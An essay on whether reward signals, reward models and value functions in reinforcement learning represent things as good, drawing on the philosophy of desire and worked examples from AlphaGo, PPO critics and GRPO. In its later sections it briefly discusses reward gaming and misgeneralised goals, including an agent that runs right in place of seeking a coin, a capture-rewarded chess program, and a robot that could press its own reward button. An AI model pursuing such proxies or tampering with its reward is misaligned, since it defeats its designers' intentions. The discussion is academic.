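# Whether reward models and reinforcement-learning value functions represent their objects as good

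## Representing something as good: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives numbers as feedback, and learns to favour the actions that bring higher numbers. Engineers call the feedback "reward" and the system's estimates of future reward "values". Both words come from ordinary talk about what is good or worth having. Whether the numbers represent anything as good is a philosophical question, and the answer depends on what it takes to represent a thing as good rather than as having some other property that good things tend to have.

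The chess program Stockfish gives a number to each position it analyses. The unit used to be the pawn, so +1.0 meant an advantage worth one pawn. That interpretation stopped making sense as the program's neural network came to rely less on counting pieces, so the developers tied the number to results instead. Now +1.0 means a 50 percent chance of winning, and 0.0 means equal chances of a win and a loss, with a draw nearly certain.

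When the chess engine Stockfish gives a position a score of +1.0, a commentator will say that White's position is good. The score may represent the position as good for White, or it may only be a forecast, which the commentator calls good because White wants to win. Suppose White is a grandmaster who wants to lose believably to a child. A score of +1.0 is bad news for her, but nobody would say that Stockfish had misjudged the position. One could reply that the score means "good for White by the standards of chess", which stays true whatever the grandmaster wants. But then it is hard to see what "good" adds to "likely to win".

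The number displayed on the screen cannot settle the matter. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a log of one Stockfish development version, records that the developers refitted the conversion from internal units to displayed ones, at 304 internal units to the pawn. This changed only the displayed numbers, and the program plays the same moves as before. If the internal number represents anything for the program, that must be because of how the program computes and uses it.

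### Good things, and things represented as good

Suppose the good wines on a restaurant's list happen to be exactly the ones that cost more than forty pounds. A new waiter who knows nothing about wine can then bring a good bottle every time by going by price. He represents good bottles without representing them *as* good.

The waiter and the guest can be wrong about a bottle for different reasons. If one of the twelve has spoiled, a guest who thinks "good" is wrong about it, while the waiter who thinks "over forty pounds" is still right. If its price was misprinted, the waiter is wrong even if the wine is excellent. In philosophy, a representation's *correctness condition* is what the world would have to be like for the representation to be accurate. The two descriptions have different correctness conditions, so they differ in content even though they cover the same bottles. *Evaluative content*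 presents a thing as good or bad, or better or worse, and not merely as having some descriptive property such as a price. The waiter's thoughts do not have evaluative content just because his choices match quality, however closely.

### The guise of the good

Philosophers have mostly discussed representing something as good in connection with human desire. The *guise of the good* is the thesis that to desire something, or to act for a reason, is to represent it as good in some way. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, traces it to Plato's early dialogues, and medieval philosophers expressed it by saying that we desire things *sub specie boni*. "Good" here does not mean morally good. A thief who wants a wallet and a psychopath who wants something cruel are not counterexamples, because each sees something good in what they want.

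The thesis becomes true by definition if, as Hobbes held, whatever a man desires is what he calls good. As Tenenbaum points out, this discards the reason for holding the thesis, which was that desire aims at something at least partly independent of it, as belief aims at truth. One could similarly define "good", for a chess program, as whatever raises the number it assigns to a position. The number would then represent positions as good, but we would learn nothing about chess programs.

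The main argument for the serious version is that desires make sense of what people do. Warren Quinn imagined a man, since nicknamed Radioman, who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds switched off, but not because he wants to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn thought that this disposition alone gives the man no reason to turn on radios, and that he would need to see the action as good in some way. A sceptic about machine values would describe a trained network in much the same way, as something that produces a certain output when it receives a certain input.

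### Goodness in the content or in the attitude

Suppose the thesis is true, and wanting a big piece of cake involves seeing it as good. On the *content view*, the mind has a representation that attributes goodness to having the cake. On the *attitude view*, the mind represents only having the cake, and goodness belongs to the way it represents this. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, explain one version of the attitude view with a comparison from language. An assertion and an order can have the same content but differ in force, and on this version desire has an evaluative force of its own.

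The most popular argument for the attitude view compares desire with belief. Someone who believes that grass is green takes this to be true, but the belief is about grass and its colour, not about truth. A small child can have it before acquiring any concept of truth. And if believing something meant believing that it is true, then believing that it is true would mean believing that it is true that it is true, and so on without end. Desire is supposed to relate to goodness as belief relates to truth, so goodness is the standard for a desire and not part of what it is about. The cake example also seems to support keeping goodness out of the content, since getting the cake satisfies the desire even if the cake does you no good.

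Grzankowski (2025), in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, accepts these observations but denies that they do much to support the attitude theorist. Content theorists claim that wanting cake consists in a further relation, perhaps judging or something like perceiving, to the content that having the cake is good. No serious content theorist has said that wanting cake is wanting the cake to be good. The desire's surface content, having the cake, determines what would satisfy it, and goodness enters only in the underlying analysis of what desiring is. The arguments from cake and from belief therefore refute only someone who puts goodness in the surface content.

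Grzankowski also rejects the quick argument for the other side, because something can be open to assessment without having a content. The argument is that loving a vicious dog is a mistake, and there can be a mistake only where something represents the dog as being a certain way, so love must represent the dog as lovable. But carrying an umbrella in the rain is appropriate, and it doesn't represent anything as prudent.

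The remaining question is partly empirical, and Grzankowski approaches it by comparing a watch with an ant. It would be odd to say that the gear driving a watch's minute hand represents the hand's position, even though the gear moves with the hand, was designed to do so, and can slip. A foraging desert ant keeps a running total of its distance and direction from the nest and heads straight back. If the nest is not where it should be, the ant searches in widening loops and stops only when it finds the nest. Something inside the ant stands in for the absent nest and guides the search. The content view of emotion predicts similar stand-ins for value, which different processes can use even when the relevant sights and sounds are gone. The attitude view predicts operations on other representations, with nothing stored for later processes to use.

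This test is easier to run on software than on people, because an engineer can often find the stored number and trace which processes read it. A number in a chess program may well pass as a stand-in, but the test would leave open whether it stands in for goodness or for winning. On the attitude view, the number could have the purely descriptive content "White wins half the time from here", and treating a position as good could consist in the program's tendency to steer towards higher numbers. Anyone looking for evaluation therefore has to examine how a system uses a number as well as what the number tracks.

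### Wanting without evaluating

All of this assumes that desire involves evaluation in some way, which many philosophers doubt. According to the theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely held, a person's desire for tea is a disposition to get tea, and any warm thoughts about tea are side effects. Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good* reconstructs Williams's related objection that it takes an "extra step" to get from wanting a thing to thinking it good.

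Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker press the objection in detail in "Desires without Guises", their chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017). They argue against the claim that whenever someone desires something, she evaluates it positively at that very time. If the evaluation is a belief, many everyday desires are counterexamples. During a business meeting, you remember a joke that is offensive and not even funny, and you want to tell it even though you see nothing good in doing so. Thomas wants to go to the kitchen in his next break to make coffee. He believes that going there is a way to get coffee, but he has formed no opinion on whether going there is good. He might form one if somebody asked him, but being ready to form a belief is not the same as having it. Pauline loves art-house cinema and badly wants to see a new French film, though it has split the critics and other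 recent French films have disappointed her. She doesn't know whether it is any good, knows she will regret going if it isn't, and suspends judgment on whether seeing it would be good.

A positive evaluation is also not enough for desire. Pollyanna, an optimist, may persuade herself that prison will be good because she'll have time to read, and still not want to go.

Some defenders of the guise of the good say that a desire is an experience in which something seems good, not a belief that it is good. Döring and Eker reply that most desires persist even when the person is having no experience. You still want a long and healthy life during dreamless sleep, when nothing seems good to you. They also deny that the Radioman case supports the guise of the good. His behaviour would be at least as baffling if he believed that turning on radios was good in itself. They suggest that if he lacks a real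 desire, it is because his urge is not integrated with his other dispositions, such as those to form long-term intentions, make plans and adopt general policies.

The joke is the weakest of the cases. Tenenbaum compares an urge that one disowns, such as a losing squash player's urge to hit his opponent with the racket, to an optical illusion in which two lines still look unequal after you have measured them. Telling the joke could likewise seem good to someone who knows better. Pauline's case assumes that she sees nothing good even in finding out, and curiosity may not work like that. On Radioman, Lauria and Deonna suggest that whether an action is odd may be a separate question from whether it is justified. A woman who represented turning on radios as good would seem irrational if she left them off.

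The cases of Thomas and the sleeper are harder to explain away for anyone who thinks that desire requires an additional belief or experience. The attitude view can accommodate them more easily because it requires only the desire itself. Its defenders still have to explain what makes the desire evaluative when a mere disposition to act is not.

If the guise of the good is true, then showing that a machine desires something would be enough to show that it represents the thing as good. If Döring and Eker are right, a machine could pursue a goal, and even desire it, without representing anything as good. So the step from "the program is trying to win" to "the program represents winning as good" needs a premise that philosophers have disputed for decades. Rejecting the premise would not show that machines represent nothing as good, since a system might evaluate some things even if not all desire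 involves evaluation. To settle the question, we have to examine the particular numbers that reward models and value functions produce.

### The numbers in reinforcement learning

A *reward* is a number that a learning system receives, or that another program computes for it, after a step or at the end of a task. A chess-playing system might receive 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and no reward during the game. The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later ones counting for less. The *policy* is the rule or network that selects the actions.

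A *value function* is a learned estimate of the return to expect from a state, or from an action in a state, under a given policy. The last phrase matters. The same chess position promises a high return to a player who will find the winning combination and a low one to a player who will blunder on the next move. When rewards come only at the end of the game, the value of a position is roughly the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which makes it a close relative of the number that Stockfish displays. (The equations come with the fuller treatment of value functions.)

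Most conversations have no clear winning outcome, like checkmate in chess, so language models need another source of reward. In the most common method, as *Large Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* describes it, trainers sample text from the model, evaluate each sample with a rule that measures how well it achieves the desired goal, and adjust the model to make text with higher reward more probable. When no simple rule works, trainers can use a *reward model* instead. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network learns from these comparisons to give a prompt and response a number, which is higher for the kind of response people preferred. That number then serves as the reward. It is called the *score* here, because "value" refers to estimates of return.

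Researchers have not agreed on how to interpret reward. Philosophers and computer scientists met in May 2026 for UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, and the announcement listed the interpretation of "reward" among the field's foundational questions. One speaker, de Font-Reaulx, asked in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in humans. Although the reward function is commonly described as representing the system's goal, *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that the trained system may not have adopted that goal. The content of the reward and the aims of the trained system therefore need separate treatment.

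### Three candidate contents and three questions

Suppose someone asks a language model whether she can take two medicines together, and it gives a fluent, reassuring and wrong answer. If a reward model assigns that answer a high number, is the number mistaken?

If the number represents how good the answer is, it is wrong, because the answer is bad and could hurt the patient. If it represents *rater approval*, meaning the judgments that the people who label training data make or would make, it may be exactly right, because raters without medical training might well have preferred that answer. If it represents *expected return*, it is accurate as long as the predicted reward follows, whatever the answer does to the patient. We usually don't need to choose among these readings, because good answers tend to please raters and answers that please raters tend to earn reward.

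Three questions help to tell the readings apart. One, already raised, is what would make the number wrong. An estimate of return is wrong if it differs from the reward that follows. It is less clear that a bare reward, which the system simply receives, can be wrong. Evaluative content ought to be open to mistakes about what is good, and in people it shows in the evidence they respond to. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Alex Gregory argues that to want to do something just is to believe that one has a reason to do it. Asked whether you want a spare plane ticket to China, you think about the sights, the food and the weather. Responsiveness to such considerations is a useful mark of evaluation, whether or not one accepts Gregory's theory.

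Next, what does the number do in the system? A number that an engineer reads off a screen and the program ignores is no better than the gear in the watch. Patrick Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk on what it would take for an AI system to have experiences that feel good or bad, sets out functional conditions that one can consider apart from consciousness. The relevant state must motivate actions of a particular kind, those that amount to taking a stance for or against the thing in question: continuing or stopping an action, pursuing or avoiding a state, approaching or withdrawing from a stimulus. Butlin's contrast case is an animal that past conditioning causes to turn left at a junction. The junction makes it turn, but turning left is not a way of being for or against the junction. (Whether a state with the right role is an evaluation or a command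 is a further dispute, which belongs with the uses of the score.)

The remaining question is whether the number tracks goodness or a descriptive stand-in when the two differ. Butlin also requires the state to track the thing's goodness or badness, and adds that this involves tracking some descriptive property, which may or may not itself be evaluative. This caution is sound, because people also detect goodness through cues such as sweetness, and saccharin fools them. So a single case in which the number follows the stand-in is weak evidence that it doesn't track goodness. The evidence is stronger if the number still follows the stand-in after the system has information that the thing is bad, as the waiter would still recommend an expensive bottle after smelling the cork.

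The answers need not be the same for every system, and they differ among Butlin's own examples. In the simplest kind of training, the reward changes a network's weights only after the network has processed an input. This is too late to affect how the network handled that input, so the reward cannot be part of an evaluation of it at the time. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, has a value network that assesses possible future positions. Its outputs change the probability of the moves that lead to those positions, and this happens during play, without any reward or learning. A deep Q-network learns to output a number for each available action. These numbers come at the end of the process of weighing up the actions and do not feed into further thinking, so Butlin likens them more to feelings of motivation than to experiences of something as good or bad.

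## What a value function estimates

AlphaGo's value network, deep Q-networks, and some of the networks that engineers use to train language models all output estimates of return. Whether such an estimate could also be an estimate of goodness depends on what would make it wrong, and we need the definitions to work that out.

### Return and value

A learning system acts in steps. In state Sₜ it takes an action Aₜ, and one step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and finds itself in a new state Sₜ₊₁. The return from step t is

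Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the *discount*, is a number from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9, the next reward counts in full, the one after it for 90 percent, and the one after that for 81 percent. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, introduce discounting because a system that never stops could otherwise run up an infinite return.

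The *state-value function* gives the expected return from a state s under a policy π (pi):

vπ(s) = Eπ[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Eπ stands for the average over everything that could happen from s onwards if π selects the actions. The *action-value function*, qπ(s, a), is the same average for a system that takes action a now and follows π afterwards. Engineers can seldom compute these exact quantities. V and Q denote their learned estimates.

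The return from now on is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step, so the exact values have to fit together:

vπ(s) = Eπ[Rₜ₊₁ + γvπ(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

This is the *Bellman equation*. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with a grid of 25 cells, on which a system moves north, south, east or west. A move that would take it off the grid leaves it in place with a reward of −1. Any move from cell A, in the top row, earns 10 and takes the system to the bottom row. Any move from cell B, also in the top row, earns 5 and takes it to the middle row. All other moves earn nothing. If the system moves at random and the discount is 0.9, the centre cell has a value of 0.7 and its neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. The neighbours' average is 0.75, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives 0.675, which rounds to 0.7 as the equation requires. Cell A has a value of 8.8, less than the reward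 of 10 for leaving it, because the system then lands in the bottom row, where its random moves often run into the edge.

### Learning a guess from a later guess

A system that knew all the probabilities could solve these equations. Usually it has to learn from what happens. It could wait until the end of each game and average the returns that have followed each state. *Temporal-difference learning* doesn't wait. After every step, it adjusts the estimate for the state the system has just left:

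V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

Suppose the estimate for the current state is 0.5. The system moves, receives a reward of 0, and arrives in a state whose estimate is 1. With a discount of 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the error is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The learning rate α (alpha) is the fraction of the error that is added to the old estimate. If α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.54.

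The 0.4, which engineers call an error, is only the difference between one estimate and a slightly better-informed one. If the first state always leads to the second, and the second's true value is 0.3, then the first's true value is 0.27. In that case, the old estimate of 0.5 was already too high, and the update made it worse. Further experience should bring both estimates down. An estimate is wrong when it differs from the expected return, regardless of the estimates for neighbouring states.

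A single loss doesn't show that a value estimate was wrong. If the only reward is 1 for a win and there is no discount, the return from any one game is either 1 or 0. An estimate of 0.54 is accurate if the system wins 54 percent of the games it plays from that position, just as a forecast of a 54 percent chance of rain is accurate if it rains on 54 percent of such days.

Suppose a system has passed through state B eight times, and a reward of 1 followed on six of them. It has been in state A once, when A led to B and no reward followed. Averaging past returns gives A a value of 0, the only return seen from there. Temporal-difference learning, repeated on the same data until it settles, gives A a value of 0.75, because A leads to B and B has a value of 0.75. If what happens after B doesn't depend on how the system got there, 0.75 will predict future returns better, and that is the only reason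 to prefer it. Gregory's traveller considers the sights and the food in China, but facts about A matter to the estimate only to the extent that they help predict reward.

### Reversing the reward

Suppose an engineer flips the sign of every reward on the grid and leaves the random policy alone. Each return is a sum of rewards, so every return and every value changes sign. Cell A drops from 8.8 to −8.8, and the bottom right-hand corner, which had one of the lowest values at −2.0, rises to 2.0. The system still visits each cell as often as before, because its policy hasn't changed.

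If the old value function represented A as a good place to be, the new one presumably represents it as a bad place, and we would expect at least one of them to be mistaken. But both are accurate, since each matches the return that follows. (The policy has to stay fixed for the values simply to change sign. A system that learned a new policy from the flipped rewards would head for an edge and push against it for ever, earning 1 per push and a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.)

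The mathematics doesn't require high values to correspond to anything desirable. A program that predicts how long a drive home will take can use elapsed minutes as its reward, with no discount. The value of each point on the route is then the number of minutes still to go, so a traffic jam has a high value. Positive numbers work as well as negative ones for prediction, but an engineer who wanted the program to choose the route would make the minutes negative.

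### Changing the policy

The bottom left-hand corner of the grid has a value of −1.9 for the random walker. The same corner has a value of 14.4 for a system that always makes the best move, because that system can repeatedly go straight to A and collect 10. The values differ because the two systems will act differently from there, so the estimate is partly about the system's own future behavior.

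The ranking of the cells by value can also change. The cell between A and B has a value of 4.4 under the random policy, less than B's 5.3. Under the best policy its value is 22.0, more than B's 19.4, because the system will take the single step to A.

This result is less damaging to the evaluative reading than it looks, because ordinary evaluations often depend on what we expect ourselves to do. Someone who has just given up smoking may think it bad to have cigarettes in the house, and she is right if she would smoke them. Another textbook example is similar. A system has to walk past a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for falling off. The quickest route runs along the edge. If the system makes a random move one time in ten, a longer path further from the edge has a higher value under its own policy, which seems sensible.

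A value function is odd in that it takes any policy as given. The ex-smoker can treat her weakness both as a fact to plan around and as something to overcome. The random walker's value function is calculated only on the assumption that the system will keep walking at random, so the fact that the system could do much better doesn't make the corner's value of −1.9 any less accurate.

The *optimal value function* gives the expected return under the best possible policy, so it doesn't depend on which policy the agent currently follows. It satisfies a version of the Bellman equation that takes the maximum over actions instead of the average. It still depends on the reward and the discount.

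### Changing the discount

An exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter describes a choice between two loops. Going left earns a reward of 1 first, then 0 on the way back to the start. Going right earns 0 first, then 2 on the way back. If the system repeats the same choice forever, going left has a value of 1/(1 − γ²) and going right has a value of 2γ/(1 − γ²).

| Discount | Value of going left | Value of going right |
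|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.47 |

The left-hand loop has the higher value when the discount factor is 0 and only the next reward counts, the two loops tie at 0.5, and the right-hand loop has the higher value at 0.9. These value functions don't disagree, because each correctly gives the return under its own discount factor, so none could count as evidence against another. People also differ in patience, but if one person says the left-hand loop is better and another says the right-hand one is, they seem to disagree, and we can ask which of them is right.

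The discount can also add a preference that nobody wrote into the reward. In another of the exercises, a designer gives a robot 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and finds that it never gets faster. If the robot is sure to escape eventually, every position in the maze has a value of exactly 1, however long the escape takes. With a discount of 0.9, a position one step from the exit still has a value of 1, while a position ten steps away has a value of about 0.39. The undiscounted values were accurate, even though the designer presumably thought all along that a quick escape was better.

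### What the game-playing networks predict

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo's value network, which takes a board position and outputs one number, its prediction of the game's result. The reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. An output of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a 75 percent chance of winning, since 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A win by half a point and a win by a large margin both count as +1, so the output does not measure the size of the player's lead.

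The team first trained the network on complete games from an online Go server. The network memorised the results of those games instead of learning to predict results from new positions. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between its output and the actual result of the game, was 0.37 on new positions and 0.19 on the training positions. The team then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game that one of its policy networks played against itself. With this training data, the error was 0.234 on new positions and 0.226 on the training positions.

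Silver and colleagues explain that they ideally wanted the value of each position under perfect play, but they estimated its value under their strongest policy instead. The two targets have different correctness conditions. Under perfect play by both sides, the result of a Go position is already settled, so an output of 0.2 could never be exactly right, though it could be as a prediction about games between imperfect players. The policy in those games also differs slightly from the one AlphaGo follows in a match, where it also searches ahead. The network therefore predicts how the game would go if a player other than AlphaGo played both sides.

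The deep Q-network, which DeepMind built to play Atari video games from the screen, has an output for each joystick action, up to 18 of them. Each output estimates the return if the system takes that action now and the best actions from then on. This return differs from the game's score because the researchers, to use the same settings for every game, set the reward to +1 whenever the score rose, −1 whenever it fell, and 0 otherwise. A gain of 10 points therefore counts the same as a gain of 500, and perfectly accurate outputs can rank an action above another that would bring in more points.

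### Critics in the training of language models

When engineers apply reinforcement learning to a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The reward usually comes only when the response is complete. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) trains another network, the *critic*, to estimate the expected final reward given the text so far. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) uses this definition, which is the usual one. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic estimates the chance that this model will reach the correct answer if it continues from the text so far.

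Suppose the critic outputs 0.3 halfway through a solution and the model then gets the answer right. In the simplest version of the method, the next token gets credit of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and training makes it more probable. If the answer is wrong, the token gets −0.3 and becomes less probable.

The value of a partial answer depends on the policy that will finish it. An elegant opening has a low value if the model cannot finish it, and a muddled one has a high value if the model usually reaches the answer from there. If a stronger model takes over, the value of the same text goes up. The value therefore measures the model's prospects from that point rather than the quality of the work so far.

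While training a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, Qi and colleagues also found two ways a critic can fail. A standard critic can output any number, and theirs produced values outside the range from 0 to 1. The correct value is an average of zeros and ones, so it must lie in that range whatever the model writes next. Restricting the outputs to the range made training stable. In the second case, the critic learned from targets that were partly its own earlier outputs, as in the temporal-difference update. It soon matched those targets almost perfectly, but this didn't mean it was predicting the actual rewards, and training remained unstable. Using the final reward as the target worked better. In both cases the critic failed to track reward, which could be established without asking whether the solutions were good.

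A critic takes up a lot of memory. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) lists four models that PPO training typically keeps in memory: the language model, the critic, the reward model and a frozen reference copy of the language model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the critic. The language model generates several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

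Before that division, if two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25 and each correct response gets 0.75. If seven are correct, each correct one gets only 0.125, and if all eight are correct, each gets 0, however good it is. The number measures how much better a response did than the others in its group, which is all that training requires.

The group average is itself an estimate of a value, which *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes as an approximation to the value of the prompt under the current policy. But the algorithm recomputes it each time from finished responses and gives every token in a response the same credit. So GRPO trains nothing that stands in for the return while a response is half-written, the way something inside the desert ant stands in for the absent nest.

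The use of critics has changed quickly. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, report that open-source developers largely abandoned them after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, performed strongly with GRPO. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, calls GRPO the de facto choice for training models to reason, but *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still describes PPO as the principal algorithm for training on human feedback. Interest in critics has also revived. In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally did better than GRPO when each update used few responses, but that GRPO caught up with larger batches. GRPO needed 256 responses per update on short mathematics problems, and about 2,000 on long tasks at a computer terminal, to match a version of PPO that relied only lightly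 on its critic.

The arguments for and against using a learned value function are about noise, memory and computation. Many of the open models trained to reason in 2025 and 2026 therefore never had one. Where there was one, it was a separate component used for training, and as Qi and colleagues point out, it can be discarded afterwards. Anyone looking for evaluation in a finished chatbot will usually have to look somewhere other than a value function.

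### "How good it is"

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto describe reward and value functions in evaluative language. They write that value functions estimate "how good it is for the agent to be in a given state". They also write that reward indicates what is good "in an immediate sense", while a value function specifies "what is good in the long run".

If the gloss is read as a definition, it settles the question, because the next sentence in the chapter defines "how good" as expected return. But the answer would then be as empty as Hobbes's version of the guise of the good. It would also imply that a traffic jam is good for the program that predicts driving times.

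The gloss works better as an aid to the reader. The formal definition of value contains only rewards, probabilities and a discount, so removing the word "good" from the text would not change any equation or algorithm. Sutton and Barto also warn designers that the reward must truly indicate what they want the system to accomplish. They point out that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. Its value function would then assign high values to positions in which it was about to win a rook and get checkmated. The warning makes sense only if a position can have a high value without being good.

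This doesn't account for one phrase in the gloss. Sutton and Barto say how good it is *for the agent*. The lost game disappointed the designer, but perhaps it went very well for a program whose only task was to capture pieces.

### Good from the agent's standpoint

Someone who thinks value functions represent goodness can accept all the results of changing the reward, the policy and the discount. They can reply that expected return is goodness from the agent's standpoint, just as rain on Saturday can be good for a farmer and bad for a bride without either of them misjudging the weather. On this view, an engineer who flips the rewards changes the agent's standpoint.

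This is a serious reply, but among other things it needs a reason to single out this particular sum. The methods that learn to predict reward can also learn to predict any other signal that can be added up over time, such as the loudness of a sound or the readings of a colour sensor. Researchers call these predictions *general value functions*. A vacuum-cleaning robot could use one to predict whether its battery will run out before it gets back to the charger. Nobody would say that the robot represents a flat battery as good. If a prediction of reward is different, the difference must come from reward itself or from what the system does with the prediction. Whether reward is the agent's goal and whether these outputs play an evaluative role are separate disputes.

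A standpoint also requires an agent. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those which search ahead using a model of their environment can act for something like reasons. If he is right, AlphaGo as a whole is a plausible candidate for such an agent. It is harder to say whose standpoint a critic's output expresses. Qi and colleagues gave some of their critics the reference answer to each problem, which the language model never saw. The output of such a critic is more like an outside observer's prediction of how well the model will do.

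Even a real agent's standpoint may include more than its predicted rewards. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that the values of people and other animals include more than their representations of reward or expected return. Her example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. Masha no longer cares about the rule that separates meat from dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", where somebody else might ask "spicy or not?". Aronowitz thinks that some of Masha's old values survive in how she divides up her options. In reinforcement learning, that division comes before any value estimate, because the estimates are for states and actions that have already been defined, often by the designer.

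The hardest step to justify is the one from being good to being represented *as* good. Suppose the identity holds for a certain agent, so that nothing could promise it a high return without being good for it. Then the test that separated the waiter from the guest no longer works, because there can be no case like the expensive but spoiled bottle. The defender may welcome this, because if the two descriptions must always apply to the same things, they have the same correctness condition, and perhaps that is enough to give them the same content.

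But this view then depends on identifying the agent's good with its total reward, and that needs an argument that doesn't just define one as the other. The human case gives some reason to doubt that such an argument will be easy to find. A woman who has spent ten years chasing promotions can correctly predict that the next one will be as satisfying as the last, and still wonder whether any of it has been good for her. A value function's estimates are accurate if they correctly predict how much reward is coming, even if that reward is the wrong thing to collect.

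## Whether reward is a goal, a training signal or evidence of value

Whether reward can be the wrong thing to collect depends on what reward is. If reward defines the system's goal, a value function predicts how well the system will do by its own standard. If reward only changes the network's weights, a value function predicts how strongly training will reinforce what the system does next, and it is hard to see why that would be good. If reward is evidence of something else, the value function may represent that instead, and it could be wrong even when it predicts the reward exactly.

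### Reward as the goal

Textbooks usually say that a reinforcement learner's task is to maximise reward, so it is natural to read the reward function as a statement of the learner's aims. Sripada works out a consequence of this reading in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* (2026). Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching cheese and 0 for reaching grapes. It might reach the grapes by accident, or because it is wrong about where an action leads. But it can't choose them *knowingly and competently*. Sripada uses this phrase to mean choosing with an accurate value function and without mistakes, and an accurate value function ranks the cheese higher.

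The agent also can't learn to care about grapes. Learning changes its value estimates and policy to get more reward, but the reward function determines how much reward it gets. Each grape yields a 0, however many the agent eats. Sripada thinks all machine learning works this way, with a criterion of success that must be set before learning starts and that learning can't revise. He infers that an agent with a bad reward function isn't truly morally responsible for the bad things it does. The same would be true of people if they are reinforcement learners, which he treats as an open empirical question.

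Sripada considers several ways to avoid this problem. A designer could let the agent learn its reward function, but then a higher-order reward function has to rank the candidates, and the agent can't revise that one. The designer could also reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and leave it to work out what that is. But an agent that started with a reward for whatever its selfish interests require could work out just as well that deceiving people is wrong, and that conclusion wouldn't motivate it.

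In Bayesian learning, people who start with different probabilities usually end up agreeing if they see enough evidence, so perhaps agents that start with different rewards could likewise converge on the right aims. Sripada replies that the reward function corresponds to the rule that scores probabilities for accuracy, which no amount of evidence changes. Starting probabilities correspond instead to an agent's initial value estimates, which experience does correct.

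In people, biology may fix less than this suggests. Sripada gives the example of a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. Nobody is born finding the team's victories rewarding, but the fan has an innate liking for athletic displays and for time with his father and friends. These likings attach him to the team, which then becomes a source of reward itself. Biology fixes in advance only the basis for such attachments.

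The argument that learning can't revise its own criterion is convincing, but it counts against the idea that reward involves evaluation. If the reward function sets the standard, then giving grapes a reward of 0 can't be a mistake, however good grapes are. Although the agent can be wrong about where the cheese is, it can't be wrong about whether cheese is worth having. This view is close to Hobbes's version of the guise of the good.

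The claim about competence also assumes that the trained agent is trying to get reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known system that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. If somebody moves the coin and the system runs past it, the system is incompetent at collecting coins by Sripada's standard, but it could equally be competent at running right.

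### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained systems will not primarily value their reward. He also argued that reward does not express how good outcomes are. The essay is about *policy-gradient* methods such as PPO. In the simplest of them, training changes the network's weights w after it has taken action a in state s:

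w ← w + αG ∇log π(a | s)

Here G is the return that followed, α is the learning rate, and the last term is the direction to move the weights to make the same action more likely in that state. Reward enters the update only as a multiplier. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, and nobody thinks a learning rate represents how good anything is.

Turner illustrates the idea with pizza. You go out with friends, take a bite, and your brain releases reward. This strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". Few of them were about reward, so you mostly come to like pizza and spending time with friends. Now suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in the can, and the robot later discovers what the button does. Turner expects the robot to leave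 the button alone, because its training has strengthened decisions about trash, and pressing the button would only make it more inclined to press the button again.

Turner disputes the objection that training should produce systems that want reward because it selects for systems that get a lot of it. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing people who care mainly about fitness. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever went along with reward in training. For example, if the goal was always the only red object, training selected just as strongly for reaching red objects.

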